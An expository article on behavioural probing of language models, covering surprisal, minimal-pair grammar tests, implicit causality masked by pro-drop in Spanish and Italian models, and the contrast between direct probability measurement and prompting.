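# Behavioural probing of language models: telling missing knowledge from competing constraints

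## What a language model's probabilities are taken to show

Behavioural probing is a method for finding out what a language model has learned about a language. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Researchers write sentences that test a single property of the language, run them through the model, and infer what it has learned from its outputs, usually the probabilities it gives to particular words. They often compare these outputs with human speakers' responses to the same sentences. If the two differ, a natural conclusion is that the model never learned the property.

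A language model can learn a pattern that its probabilities hardly show. Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, tested models of English, Chinese, Spanish and Italian for a habit of interpretation that people share across languages. The English and Chinese models showed the habit, but the Spanish and Italian models hardly did. Most of the Spanish and Italian models had learned it, but a separate piece of grammar that they had also learned kept it from showing. Anyone following the standard method would have wrongly reported that these models lacked the knowledge.

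### From text to probabilities

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a score for every item in its vocabulary (words, or pieces of words) and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An autoregressive model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, predicts each word from the words before it. After "The keys to the cabinet" it spreads its probability over everything that might come next: "are", "were", "in", and thousands of less likely words. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence:

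P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given".

A masked model, such as Google's BERT, predicts a blanked-out word from the words on both sides, so a test sentence also needs words after the blank. Davis and van Schijndel worked with masked models, so their English sentences continue after the blank with "was there", which gives no clue to who the missing pronoun refers to.

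Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In "the man admired the woman because ___ was there", BERT gave "he" a score of 0.01 and "she" a score of 0.97. The surprisal of "he" is −log₂ 0.01, about 6.6 bits, and that of "she" is −log₂ 0.97, about 0.04 bits. An autoregressive model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the surprisal of the sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

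Psycholinguists use a language model's probabilities to study how people process language. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a family of theories in which less predictable words are harder to read. Language models can estimate how predictable each upcoming word is. For this reason, Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, see them as possible infrastructure for studying human prediction, though they think mainstream models have been developing in an unhelpful direction.

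A string's probability alone does not test a model's knowledge of grammar, because a model that knows English can still give an ungrammatical string a higher probability than a grammatical one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) show why in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. These are surprisals of about 49 and 55 bits, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable. The grammatical sentence is less probable because its words are rarer. Length, plausibility and grammar also affect the total.

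### The agreement test

The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test. Take "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". Everything before the verb is identical, so the tester can ask whether

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

To give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to treat "keys" as plural and link the verb to it rather than to "cabinet", which is closer. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A model that matched every verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". "Are" might also be more probable for some reason unrelated to the subject, so testers run the test with a singular subject too. Futrell and Mahowald report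 that GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular subject. People choosing verb forms for such sentences were right 85% of the time.

The method goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which compared the probabilities a language model gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb in sentences from Wikipedia. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models at the time, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state. It gave the wrong form the higher probability in 6.78% of cases. A similar network trained specifically to predict the verb's number was wrong in 0.83%. The language model's overall error rate is low partly because most sentences are easy. Networks trained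 on the number task had error rates below 5% even when given only the nouns of each sentence. On the hardest sentences, with several attractors, the language model did worse than chance. A much larger model from Google, with about a billion parameters, was wrong in 28.5% of cases with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words does not provide enough of a signal for learning agreement.

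Later results contradicted this as a general claim. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, ran the same test and found that LSTMs do learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Millière adds that BERT later performed almost perfectly on it, with no noticeable decline as the number of attractors increased. The test remained in use, and Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, already describe it as a standard way to probe what such models know of syntax.

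A model with no information about the subject should guess, which gives 50% errors. A worse-than-chance score means that something pulls the model towards the wrong answer, and Linzen and colleagues suggested that the attractors actively confused the network. The likely cause is a recency bias, a preference for linking a word to the nearest earlier candidate regardless of grammar. But the error rate does not show whether the model also had some knowledge of subjects that the bias overrode, because a model with a recency bias and no knowledge of subjects would get every sentence wrong in which an attractor comes last before the verb.

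### Two preferences that collide

Agreement has a right answer, whereas implicit causality, the pattern that Davis and van Schijndel studied, is a tendency. Some verbs make people expect the subject to be the cause of what happened, and others make them expect the object. Davis and van Schijndel give the examples "Lavender frightened Kate because she was so terrifying" and "Lavender admired Kate because she was so amazing". Grammatically, "she" could be either woman in both sentences, but English speakers overwhelmingly take it to be Lavender after "frightened" and Kate after "admired".

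Davis and van Schijndel measured such a preference in a model's probabilities by using a man and a woman in each sentence, so that the choice between "he" and "she" shows which person the pronoun refers to. BERT gave "she" a probability of 0.97 after "the man admired the woman because", which fits the human pattern. This result alone proves little, because "the woman" is also the nearer noun and a recency bias would favour "she" after any verb. The test is therefore whether the preference shifts when the verb changes, with each noun appearing as both subject and object across the sentences.

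The conflict comes from pro-drop, the omission of subject pronouns. This is usual in Spanish and Italian, where the verb ending generally shows who is meant. An English equivalent would be to say "likes BERT" and leave the listener to supply "she". The test measures the probability that a Spanish model gives to a pronoun where Spanish usually omits one. Implicit causality raises the probability of a pronoun that refers to one of the two people, while pro-drop lowers the probability of every pronoun in that position.

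A constraint is a preference of this sort, for or against some form, that can conflict with other preferences. The outcome depends on how the constraints are weighted or ranked, but one constraint can even out the probability differences that would otherwise reveal another. Earlier researchers mostly blamed crude shortcuts, such as sensitivity to sentence length, for hiding a model's knowledge. In this case the interference comes from real grammar, since a Spanish model that disfavours subject pronouns has learned something true about Spanish.

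### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished having knowledge from showing it. Noam Chomsky (1965), quoted in *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024), defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". For example, someone who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

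Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines, drawing on how psychologists apply it to infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface, so the dropping may come from poor motor control rather than ignorance. Similar reasoning led to the opposite conclusion about the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some vocabulary but never acquired the syntax. Because he still failed when he didn't have to speak, it became safer to conclude that the capacity was missing. Some failures can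 be explained without such tests. An English speaker who has never learned Mandarin does not understand it because they lack the knowledge.

Using probabilities seemed to remove one such obstacle for language models. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, note that a base model, one trained only on word prediction, may be unable to answer a test question in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible completions. That is a good reason to look at probabilities, but they are not a direct measure of competence, and in the Spanish and Italian models the probabilities themselves were misleading.

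### What it could mean for a model to know something

"Knowledge" can refer to a disposition. In this sense, a model knows about implicit causality if its pronoun preferences would follow the verb under suitable conditions, just as dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Whether a model has this knowledge then depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable. Weakening the model's tendency to drop pronouns seems a fair condition. Training it on thousands of implicit-causality sentences does not, because nearly any model might pass afterwards. Similarly, an English speaker does not know Mandarin just because he would understand it after enough lessons.

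The word can also refer to an internal state that causes behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions which together suffice for saying that a state R inside a system represents some feature z. R has to carry information about z. The system has to be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it has to enable robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. And R has to play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The measure of information is

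I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where H is entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable, and the condition holds when the result is greater than zero.

For implicit causality, z could be the verb's bias and R a pattern of activity that arises once the model has processed "admired". If half the verbs in a test favour the subject and half the object, the bias amounts to one bit, and a pattern that always identifies the bias carries that whole bit. But being able to read the bias off the pattern shows only that the first condition is met. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the printing works as well as about the streets. The map represents only the streets because only the information about them helps its owner get around.

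Yetman declines to tie representation to success. Someone who aligns the Toronto map the wrong way gets lost reliably and still has a map. By the same reasoning a model could represent the bias of a verb correctly and give pronoun probabilities that no Spanish speaker would recognise. The conditions do ask for robust behaviour of some kind, so they offer no grounds for crediting a model with a state that never affects any output. A claim of hidden knowledge needs some circumstance in which the knowledge comes out, on this reading as much as on the dispositional one. (Whether a representation that meets the conditions deserves the name "knowledge" is a question on which Yetman stays neutral.)

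### Whether the distinction carries over

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance. People know how clauses nest, but they stumble over "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost turned up" because their working memory gives out, and with more time they often work the sentence out. Katzir holds that a language model has nothing corresponding to this memory limit, so its behaviour directly reflects its competence, and when it misreads a sentence its knowledge is at fault. His example was GPT-3.5, which did no better on a sentence of this type when he told it to think longer. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, 2025) restates the objection and argues that speakers can tell an improbable sentence from an incorrect one, while a model provides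 only probabilities. The paper allows that the probabilities in a minimal pair can still be informative, and that research into the internals of models may yet find a notion of correctness there.

The part about extra time is now out of date. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and van Duijn and colleagues report that these do much better on a decoding task that GPT-4 had often failed. GPT-4 deciphered a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a probable sentence and in 13% when it was an improbable one. Van Duijn and colleagues take so large a gap as a sign that the model did not robustly understand the task, and they may well be right. But the gap is also hard to reconcile with the idea that behaviour directly reflects competence, since the likelihood of the answer has nothing to do with the code.

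Millière's reply to Katzir largely gives up the comparison with human memory. Millière sees a closer analogue in a syntactic feature that the model misrepresents, which experimenters can discover by intervening on its internal activity, or in several circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a computation) competing for influence over the output. Either could show that a model has a capacity which its behaviour does not always reflect. Futrell and Mahowald argue from linguistic method that, just as linguists infer people's competence from acceptability judgements, which memory, word frequency and plausibility also affect, they can draw the same inference about a network with enough controlled data. Some researchers have begun to add evidence from inside the model. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues combine minimal pairs with an analysis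 of activity across the model's layers, on the grounds that output-based tests may not represent its competence accurately.

Competing circuits are the better model for the Spanish and Italian case, but Katzir still has a point. A reader's memory lapse is not part of English, whereas the constraint that hides implicit causality in a Spanish model is something the model learned about Spanish. The model gets the interaction between the two constraints wrong, and a linguist could fairly call that a gap in competence. Davis and van Schijndel also count it as something the model failed to learn, but distinguish it from never having learned that "frightened" and "admired" point to different people.

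## Choosing a measurement

A tester can compare the probabilities of two whole sentences or of two words at one point in a sentence, compute a substitute score for a masked model, or ask the model in words. This choice can change the conclusion. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested a 12-billion-parameter model with extra training on Ukrainian, using 300 pairs of sentences that address someone by name. Standard Ukrainian puts the name in a special form, the vocative, so "Olezhe, come in" is correct and "Oleh, come in" is not. The model gave the correct sentence the higher total probability in 56% of pairs, which is close to guessing. When the testers divided each sentence's log probability by its length, the figure rose to 95%.

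### Whole sentences

The total probability of a sentence is the most general measure. It works for word order as well as agreement, because the tester does not have to decide which word carries the error. But it also depends on everything else about the sentence, including how likely anyone is to say such a thing.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out when comparing two sentences is legitimate. They treat a string of words as the result of two steps: a speaker picks a message, then puts it into words, with or without a grammatical error. The probability of a string s is then

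P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where the sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to convey m. P(g | m) is the probability of getting the grammar right, or wrong, in conveying it. P(s | m, g) is the probability that s is the string that comes out.

A few assumptions make the formula usable, chiefly that each message has exactly one grammatical sentence and that errors are rare. A grammatical sentence then gets nearly all its probability from its own message, so P(s) ≈ P(m). An ungrammatical string s′ gets its probability only from slips. If speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and there are K different errors they could make, a string one error away from the correct wording has

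P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m).

Suppose ε is 1 in 100 and K is 10. The correct sentence is then 1,000 times as probable as any one botched version, a difference of about 10 bits. P(m) appears in both formulas and cancels, so the comparison isolates the grammar. When the two strings express different messages, the message probabilities do not cancel. If the ungrammatical string's message is 5,000 times as common as the grammatical string's, the ungrammatical string is five times as probable.

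Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". People seldom mention several moons, and the rarity of that message lowers the probability more than the grammatical error does. In the same way, a model might reasonably assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

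In a proper minimal pair, the sentences differ by one word, and the ungrammatical one is very probably a failed attempt to express the message of the grammatical one. "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moons emerge", but it is also one error away from "The moon emerges", which the speaker more likely meant. Hu and colleagues nevertheless count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the seven minimal pairs in their set, which looks doubtful by their own definition. A tester who relied on this pair would conclude that GPT-2 had got the agreement wrong.

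They derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and the Chinese ones were two smaller models. The first prediction is that an implausible message lowers the probability of both sentences in its pair, so the two log probabilities should rise and fall together across many pairs. The log probabilities were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the meanings of the paired sentences moved apart. This is weak support for the theory, because two sentences that differ by one word would have similar probabilities even in a model based only on how common each word is.

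The second prediction links the model's probabilities to human judgements. If the message cancels, the difference in log probability within a pair and the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences should both reflect the seriousness of the error. Hu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings of sentence pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a textbook of Chinese syntax. The two differences correlated in both English and Chinese. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs with less similar meanings, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear trend.

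### Sentences without partners

The third prediction is that when a tester mixes unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on many topics, the differences between their messages will overwhelm the differences in grammar. The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC (area under the curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

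Hu and colleagues also tried scores that correct for the most obvious distractions. Length normalisation divides the log probability of a sentence by its number of tokens, N. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in a model's vocabulary.) SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for rare words too:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P₁(s)] / N

Here P₁(s) is the probability the sentence would have if every token appeared at its overall frequency regardless of context. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The ancient crustaceans expired" than to "Snails died the old". SLOR would compensate for the unusual words in the first sentence. Computing SLOR requires the token frequencies in the model's training text, which developers often keep private. Hu and colleagues estimated them from a million samples of public web text.

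These two corrections gave the best separation, but no score had an AUC above 0.75. On ordinary minimal pairs, the models chose correctly about 80% of the time. Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, but AUC uses a randomly chosen ungrammatical sentence, while minimal-pair accuracy uses the matched one. For the best corrected scores, pairing therefore helps less than the phrase "poor separation" suggests.

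The linguists Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther reject the method because of the overlap. They argue that people can tell a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version beside it, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people. They also argue that if probability revealed grammaticality, the good sentences should all score above some threshold and the bad ones below it.

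No probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical strings if a language model gives any ungrammatical string a nonzero probability. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to at most 1, so at most a thousand strings can have a probability of 0.001 or more, and any other threshold above zero also leaves room for only finitely many. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because a sentence can always be made longer, so infinitely many of them must be less probable than an ungrammatical string such as "Snails died the old". The lack of a threshold in raw probability is therefore not evidence about what the model has learned.

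The point about people is harder to dismiss, because English speakers hear Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical without comparing it with another sentence. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit whatever is being tested. That is a good defence of using pairs to look for knowledge of a particular rule, but it does not establish that a model distinguishes in general between ungrammatical sentences and merely unlikely ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) still treats it as unclear whether contrasts in probability reflect grammaticality or only likelihood.

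### Dividing by length

Correcting for length can reverse the ranking of the two sentences in a pair. Suppose the grammatical sentence has a surprisal of 30 bits over 6 tokens and the ungrammatical one has 33 bits over 7, because the wrong form splits into an extra token. The grammatical sentence is eight times as probable, but its surprisal per token is higher, at 5 bits against about 4.7, so the per-token measure favours the ungrammatical sentence.

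Correcting for length raised accuracy on some of the Ukrainian tests and lowered it on others. Vocative forms are on average about half a token longer than the plain names, which tends to lower their total probability. Across the 19 models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested, accuracy on the vocative was 15% by total probability and 32% per token. The same correction lowered accuracy from 95% to 89% on subject–verb agreement and from 77% to 65% on phrases copied from Russian. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, found a similar drop on a Chinese test set, where Llama-3 fell from 83.2% to 74.5%. A gentler correction, which divides by ((5 + N)/6)^0.8 instead of the token count N, gave 80.3%.

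The safest course is to choose pairs whose members have the same number of tokens, since dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change which is higher. Where this is impossible, a tester can report results with and without the division and treat a large disagreement as a sign that length is affecting them. Length does not explain the whole vocative result, because 32% is still well below the 50% that guessing would give. Something else makes the models favour the plain name, and as with the agreement errors in the earlier LSTM, a score below chance does not show whether they also know the vocative.

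Babarytskyi and colleagues tested models on Ukrainian phrases copied from Russian, using an answer key based on spelling rules and usage handbooks. On the few items that models mostly got wrong, they preferred the wording that Ukrainians commonly use. A model can therefore be marked wrong on these items because it has learned the language accurately.

### One critical word

A tester who knows where the error shows up can measure the probability of that word alone. In an autoregressive model, everything before the first difference between two sentences contributes equally to both, so the difference in their total log probabilities is the difference at the critical word plus any differences at later words. For example, a model might assign "on the table" a higher probability after "The keys to the cabinet is" than after "The keys to the cabinet are", for reasons unrelated to "keys". This would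 affect the total without affecting the probability of the verb.

Measuring probability only at the critical word can make a pair usable even when comparing whole sentences fails. The rare name lowers the probability of "Cordelia went to the store herself" relative to "He went to the store herself". But the error appears only at "herself", so the tester can compare the probability of "herself" after "Cordelia went to the store" with its probability after "He went to the store". The rarity of "Cordelia" then no longer counts directly, because the name is part of the given context.

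Comparing next-word probabilities requires a word that reveals the answer, and some questions don't have one. After "John frightened Bill because", the next word is likely to be "he" whether the model links it to John or to Bill. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives this as its reason for asking models in words instead. Davis and van Schijndel avoided the problem by using a man and a woman in each sentence, so that the pronoun shows which person it refers to. Even then, "he" and "she" can both lose probability to other words, as pronouns do in Spanish, where they are often omitted. In that case, the ratio of their probabilities is more informative than the difference.

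Many words consist of several tokens, whose surprisals must be added to get the surprisal of the word. Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a word with a space before it as different from the same letters without one, so a tester who enters the word on its own may measure the wrong item. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) used surprisal to study how Spanish speakers learn and read words. Its first version contained a tokenisation error and other mistakes, and the recalculation changed some estimates and one conclusion.

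Surprisal also depends on how much context the model is given. In Portillo López's reading passages, the average surprisal of a word was 4.64 bits with the whole preceding passage as context and 7.48 bits with only three words. Figures from two studies are comparable only if the models had similar amounts of context.

### Scores for masked models

A masked model sees the words on both sides of a blank, so multiplying its predictions does not give the probability of a sentence. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester blanks out each word in turn, records the log probability of the missing word given all the others, and adds up the results:

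PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other words in s)

This score can rank sentences, but it behaves differently from a true log probability. In "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the plural "keys" lowers the probability of "is" when the verb is blanked out, and the singular "is" lowers the probability of "keys" when the noun is blanked out. A single error can therefore lower the score twice.

Words split into several tokens also distort the score. If a model splits "accordion" into "accord" and "ion", and the tester hides only the first piece, the model can easily guess it from the second. Long and rare words then look far more predictable than they are. A refined version of the score hides both the token being scored and all later tokens of the same word. Portillo López used this version for two Spanish masked models, BETO and BERTIN.

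When a test depends on one critical word, a tester can score that word alone instead of the whole sentence, as Davis and van Schijndel did. Portillo López put the noun at the end of a fixed sentence, "la mamá cogió el ___" ("mom picked up the ___", with the article that fits the noun), so that the two masked models and an autoregressive one all had the same four words as context. Even so, the models' rankings of how surprising the nouns were correlated only moderately, at about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. A mismatch between one model and people may therefore be better evidence about that model than about what can be learned from word prediction.

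### Asking the model in words

Asking the model a question in words is easy, works with models whose probabilities are private, and resembles what linguists do with people. But it also requires more of the model. Hu and colleagues point out that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could have the same knowledge of sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical.

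Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurement with prompting in four experiments. Each used a different task: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between endings (as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"), judging sentences one at a time, and picking the better of two sentences. For each task, they measured the probabilities of the words or sentences directly and also put the question to the models in three different wordings. They tested six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three from Google's Flan-T5 series, the smallest with 80 million parameters.

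Direct probabilities nearly always did best. One notable exception was a small trial in Chinese, in which GPT-3.5 got 80% of the comparisons right when asked and 60% by direct probability. When the models judged grammar in words, those that beat chance were more accurate when shown both sentences together than one at a time. In general, the further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question cannot prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

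Part of the gap on single sentences came from the scoring. The probability test only required a model to rank the good sentence above the bad one, while the test of its worded answers required it to favour "yes" for the good sentence and "no" for the bad one. A model that favoured "yes" for every sentence, but more strongly for good ones, would have done well by the first standard and badly by the second.

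*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies an idea from developmental psychology to language models. Children often fail a test because of its task demands, the parts unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding what the experimenter wants. If models are similar, a demanding test should hurt weak models most. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on easier and harder versions of the same tasks. For grammar and word prediction, the easier version measured probability directly and the harder one asked a question in words. For two kinds of reasoning puzzle, the model chose between given answers in the easier version and had to produce one in the harder version.

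The gap between the versions shrank as models grew, and this effect was statistically significant for word prediction, analogies and grammar, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families showed little change with size, probably because they were hardly better than chance at any size when asked in words. A second test, which compared ten stages in the training of a single model, gives more direct evidence. The model's direct word predictions soon levelled off, while its predictions in answer to a question kept improving for longer, so for a while the harder test largely missed an ability the model already had.

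### What has changed since

The gap has reversed in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 sentence pairs. Direct probabilities were more accurate than answers in words for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for models at or above that size.

Training matters as well as size. Ide and colleagues compared nine ways of getting a judgement from a model. In one, they put the sentence after a statement that it is grammatically acceptable and measured the probability of the whole text. In another, they asked whether a sentence was acceptable and recorded how probable "yes" was relative to "no". They did this for both sentences in a pair and counted the model as right if the acceptable one got the higher "yes" score, so a general lean towards "yes" was not a problem.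 The table gives the percentage of correct choices on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs. The "Instruct" models were trained further to follow instructions.

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-3-Instruct | Qwen2 | Qwen2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log probability | 79.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Log probability per token | 77.1 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| Log probability after a statement that the sentence is acceptable | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
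| Choosing between sentences A and B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Relative probability of "yes" | 73.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

People scored 88.6% on the same test. Using only total probability would have put Llama-3-Instruct more than ten points below people, while comparing "yes" scores would have shown no difference. But for plain Llama-3, the "yes" score is the worst method in the table.

Instruction training also seems to make direct probabilities a slightly poorer guide to grammar. Total probability did slightly worse after training in both families in the table. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested six multilingual models before and after such training, and five got worse on the Ukrainian pairs. For a tester who relies on probabilities, the base version is therefore the better choice if there is one.

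Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested a subtler kind of knowledge in newer models. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to a friend, and nothing else to anyone, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak marked the stress with capitals, bold, italics and similar devices in 282 pairs of sentences, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. All the models did better than chance when measured by direct probability, which was again the better method for the smaller ones. But the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose between the two sentences, and the largest was right in up to 95.3% of cases.

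Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely produce bold type or capitals unprompted, and that this tendency hides what they know about stress, though less so when they only have to judge a sentence. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to produce. Accuracy by direct probability fell more than accuracy in the choice task. If each model with each of two question wordings counts as one case, the choice task was significantly more accurate in twelve cases, up from five.

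The result fits the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. Both sentences in a pair contain the same kind of marking, so a general tendency to avoid it should cancel out, just as the message does in Hu and colleagues' theory. The tendency could change which sentence wins only if it varied with the word or its position. That is plausible, since people emphasise some words more than others, but the experiment did not measure it. If Pasternak is right, a learned stylistic preference is hiding knowledge of meaning, much as pro-drop hides implicit causality in Spanish.

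### Answers that depend on the order

Two-option questions can introduce a bias towards one letter. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed each pair of sentences twice, swapping which was labelled A and which B. Ten of their 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, because they nearly always picked the same letter.

If a model picks the same letter whichever order the sentences are in, its accuracy in the choice task still seems to measure more than its preference for that letter, contrary to what Babarytskyi and colleagues infer. For each order, they computed how far the model favoured the correct answer, as a difference of log probabilities, and then averaged the two. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 units and the correct sentence by 1. The result is 3 + 1 = 4 when the correct sentence is A, and −3 + 1 = −2 when it is B. The model picks A both times, so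 its choice of sentence flips, but averaging cancels the letter preference and leaves 1, the preference for the correct sentence.

The base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters looks like such a case. It chose the same sentence in both orders in only 19% of pairs, but its averaged answers were right in 85%, compared with 80% by direct probability. If the model had only a constant preference for one letter, averaging would have cancelled it out and left accuracy near 50%. It seems more likely that the model can tell which sentence is better, but a stronger preference for one letter usually decides its answer. Some of the smallest models scored about 50% after averaging, so this test shows no sign that they can tell which sentence is better.

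Asking each question with the answer options in both orders takes little extra effort and helps to separate missing knowledge from a preference for one letter. If a model's answers are inconsistent between the orders but its average accuracy is high, it has knowledge that the letter preference hides. If the average is near chance, the answers give no evidence of that knowledge.

### Whether the methods measure the same thing

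A question that gets more accurate answers from a model is not necessarily a better measure of the model's probabilities. Song and colleagues found that asking the model and comparing its probabilities often gave different results for individual pairs, even when both methods were accurate overall. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

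The researchers then tested whether a model uses its own probabilities when it answers. If it does, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The answers did contain information about English, but they predicted the similar model's probabilities about as well as the model's own. This is a null result from open models only, so other settings could still show an effect.

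*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Nearly all the models it covers scored lower when measured by direct probability than when answering in words, and in several cases the two sets of scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But the paper counts the share of "true" responses as accuracy, so a model inclined to answer "true" would score well without drawing any inference.

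Hu and Levy suggested that a model's probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to its performance. Pasternak proposes a looser comparison, in which probabilities test something like production and questions test something like comprehension. This fits the newer results better, because neither method is always more accurate. Under this comparison, if a model answers correctly but its probabilities show no sign of the information, a tester can conclude that the information is somewhere in the model, but not that it plays any part in predicting words. A claim that another constraint is overriding the information during word prediction needs evidence from the predictions themselves.

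### Which models allow it

Direct measurement requires the probability of text that the tester supplies. An interface that reports probabilities only for words the model generates cannot score a given sentence, but it can be used to compare two candidates for a critical word if both appear among the options it lists.

Commercial providers have mostly stopped giving access to the token probabilities this method needs. In 2023, OpenAI removed the option of obtaining arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most commercial models do not provide the necessary probabilities, and they tested only open ones. In November 2026, Babarytskyi and colleagues could not test whether large closed models also prefer the plain name to the vocative, because researchers can often only question those models in words.

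Open models are therefore the practical choice for this kind of research, and some are now large enough for either method to work well. With a closed model, a tester can still ask about both members of a pair, in both orders and in several wordings. Consistently correct answers are evidence of knowledge. Wrong or inconsistent answers are harder to interpret, because without the probabilities the tester can't check whether the question itself caused the failure.

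## Checking what people do on the same task

A model's answers count as a mismatch only if people answer differently on a comparable task. For implicit causality, the human data usually come from norms, which list how often people took each verb's subject, rather than its object, to be the cause. Davis and van Schijndel used a different set of norms for each of their four languages, and the people in those four studies had done different tasks.

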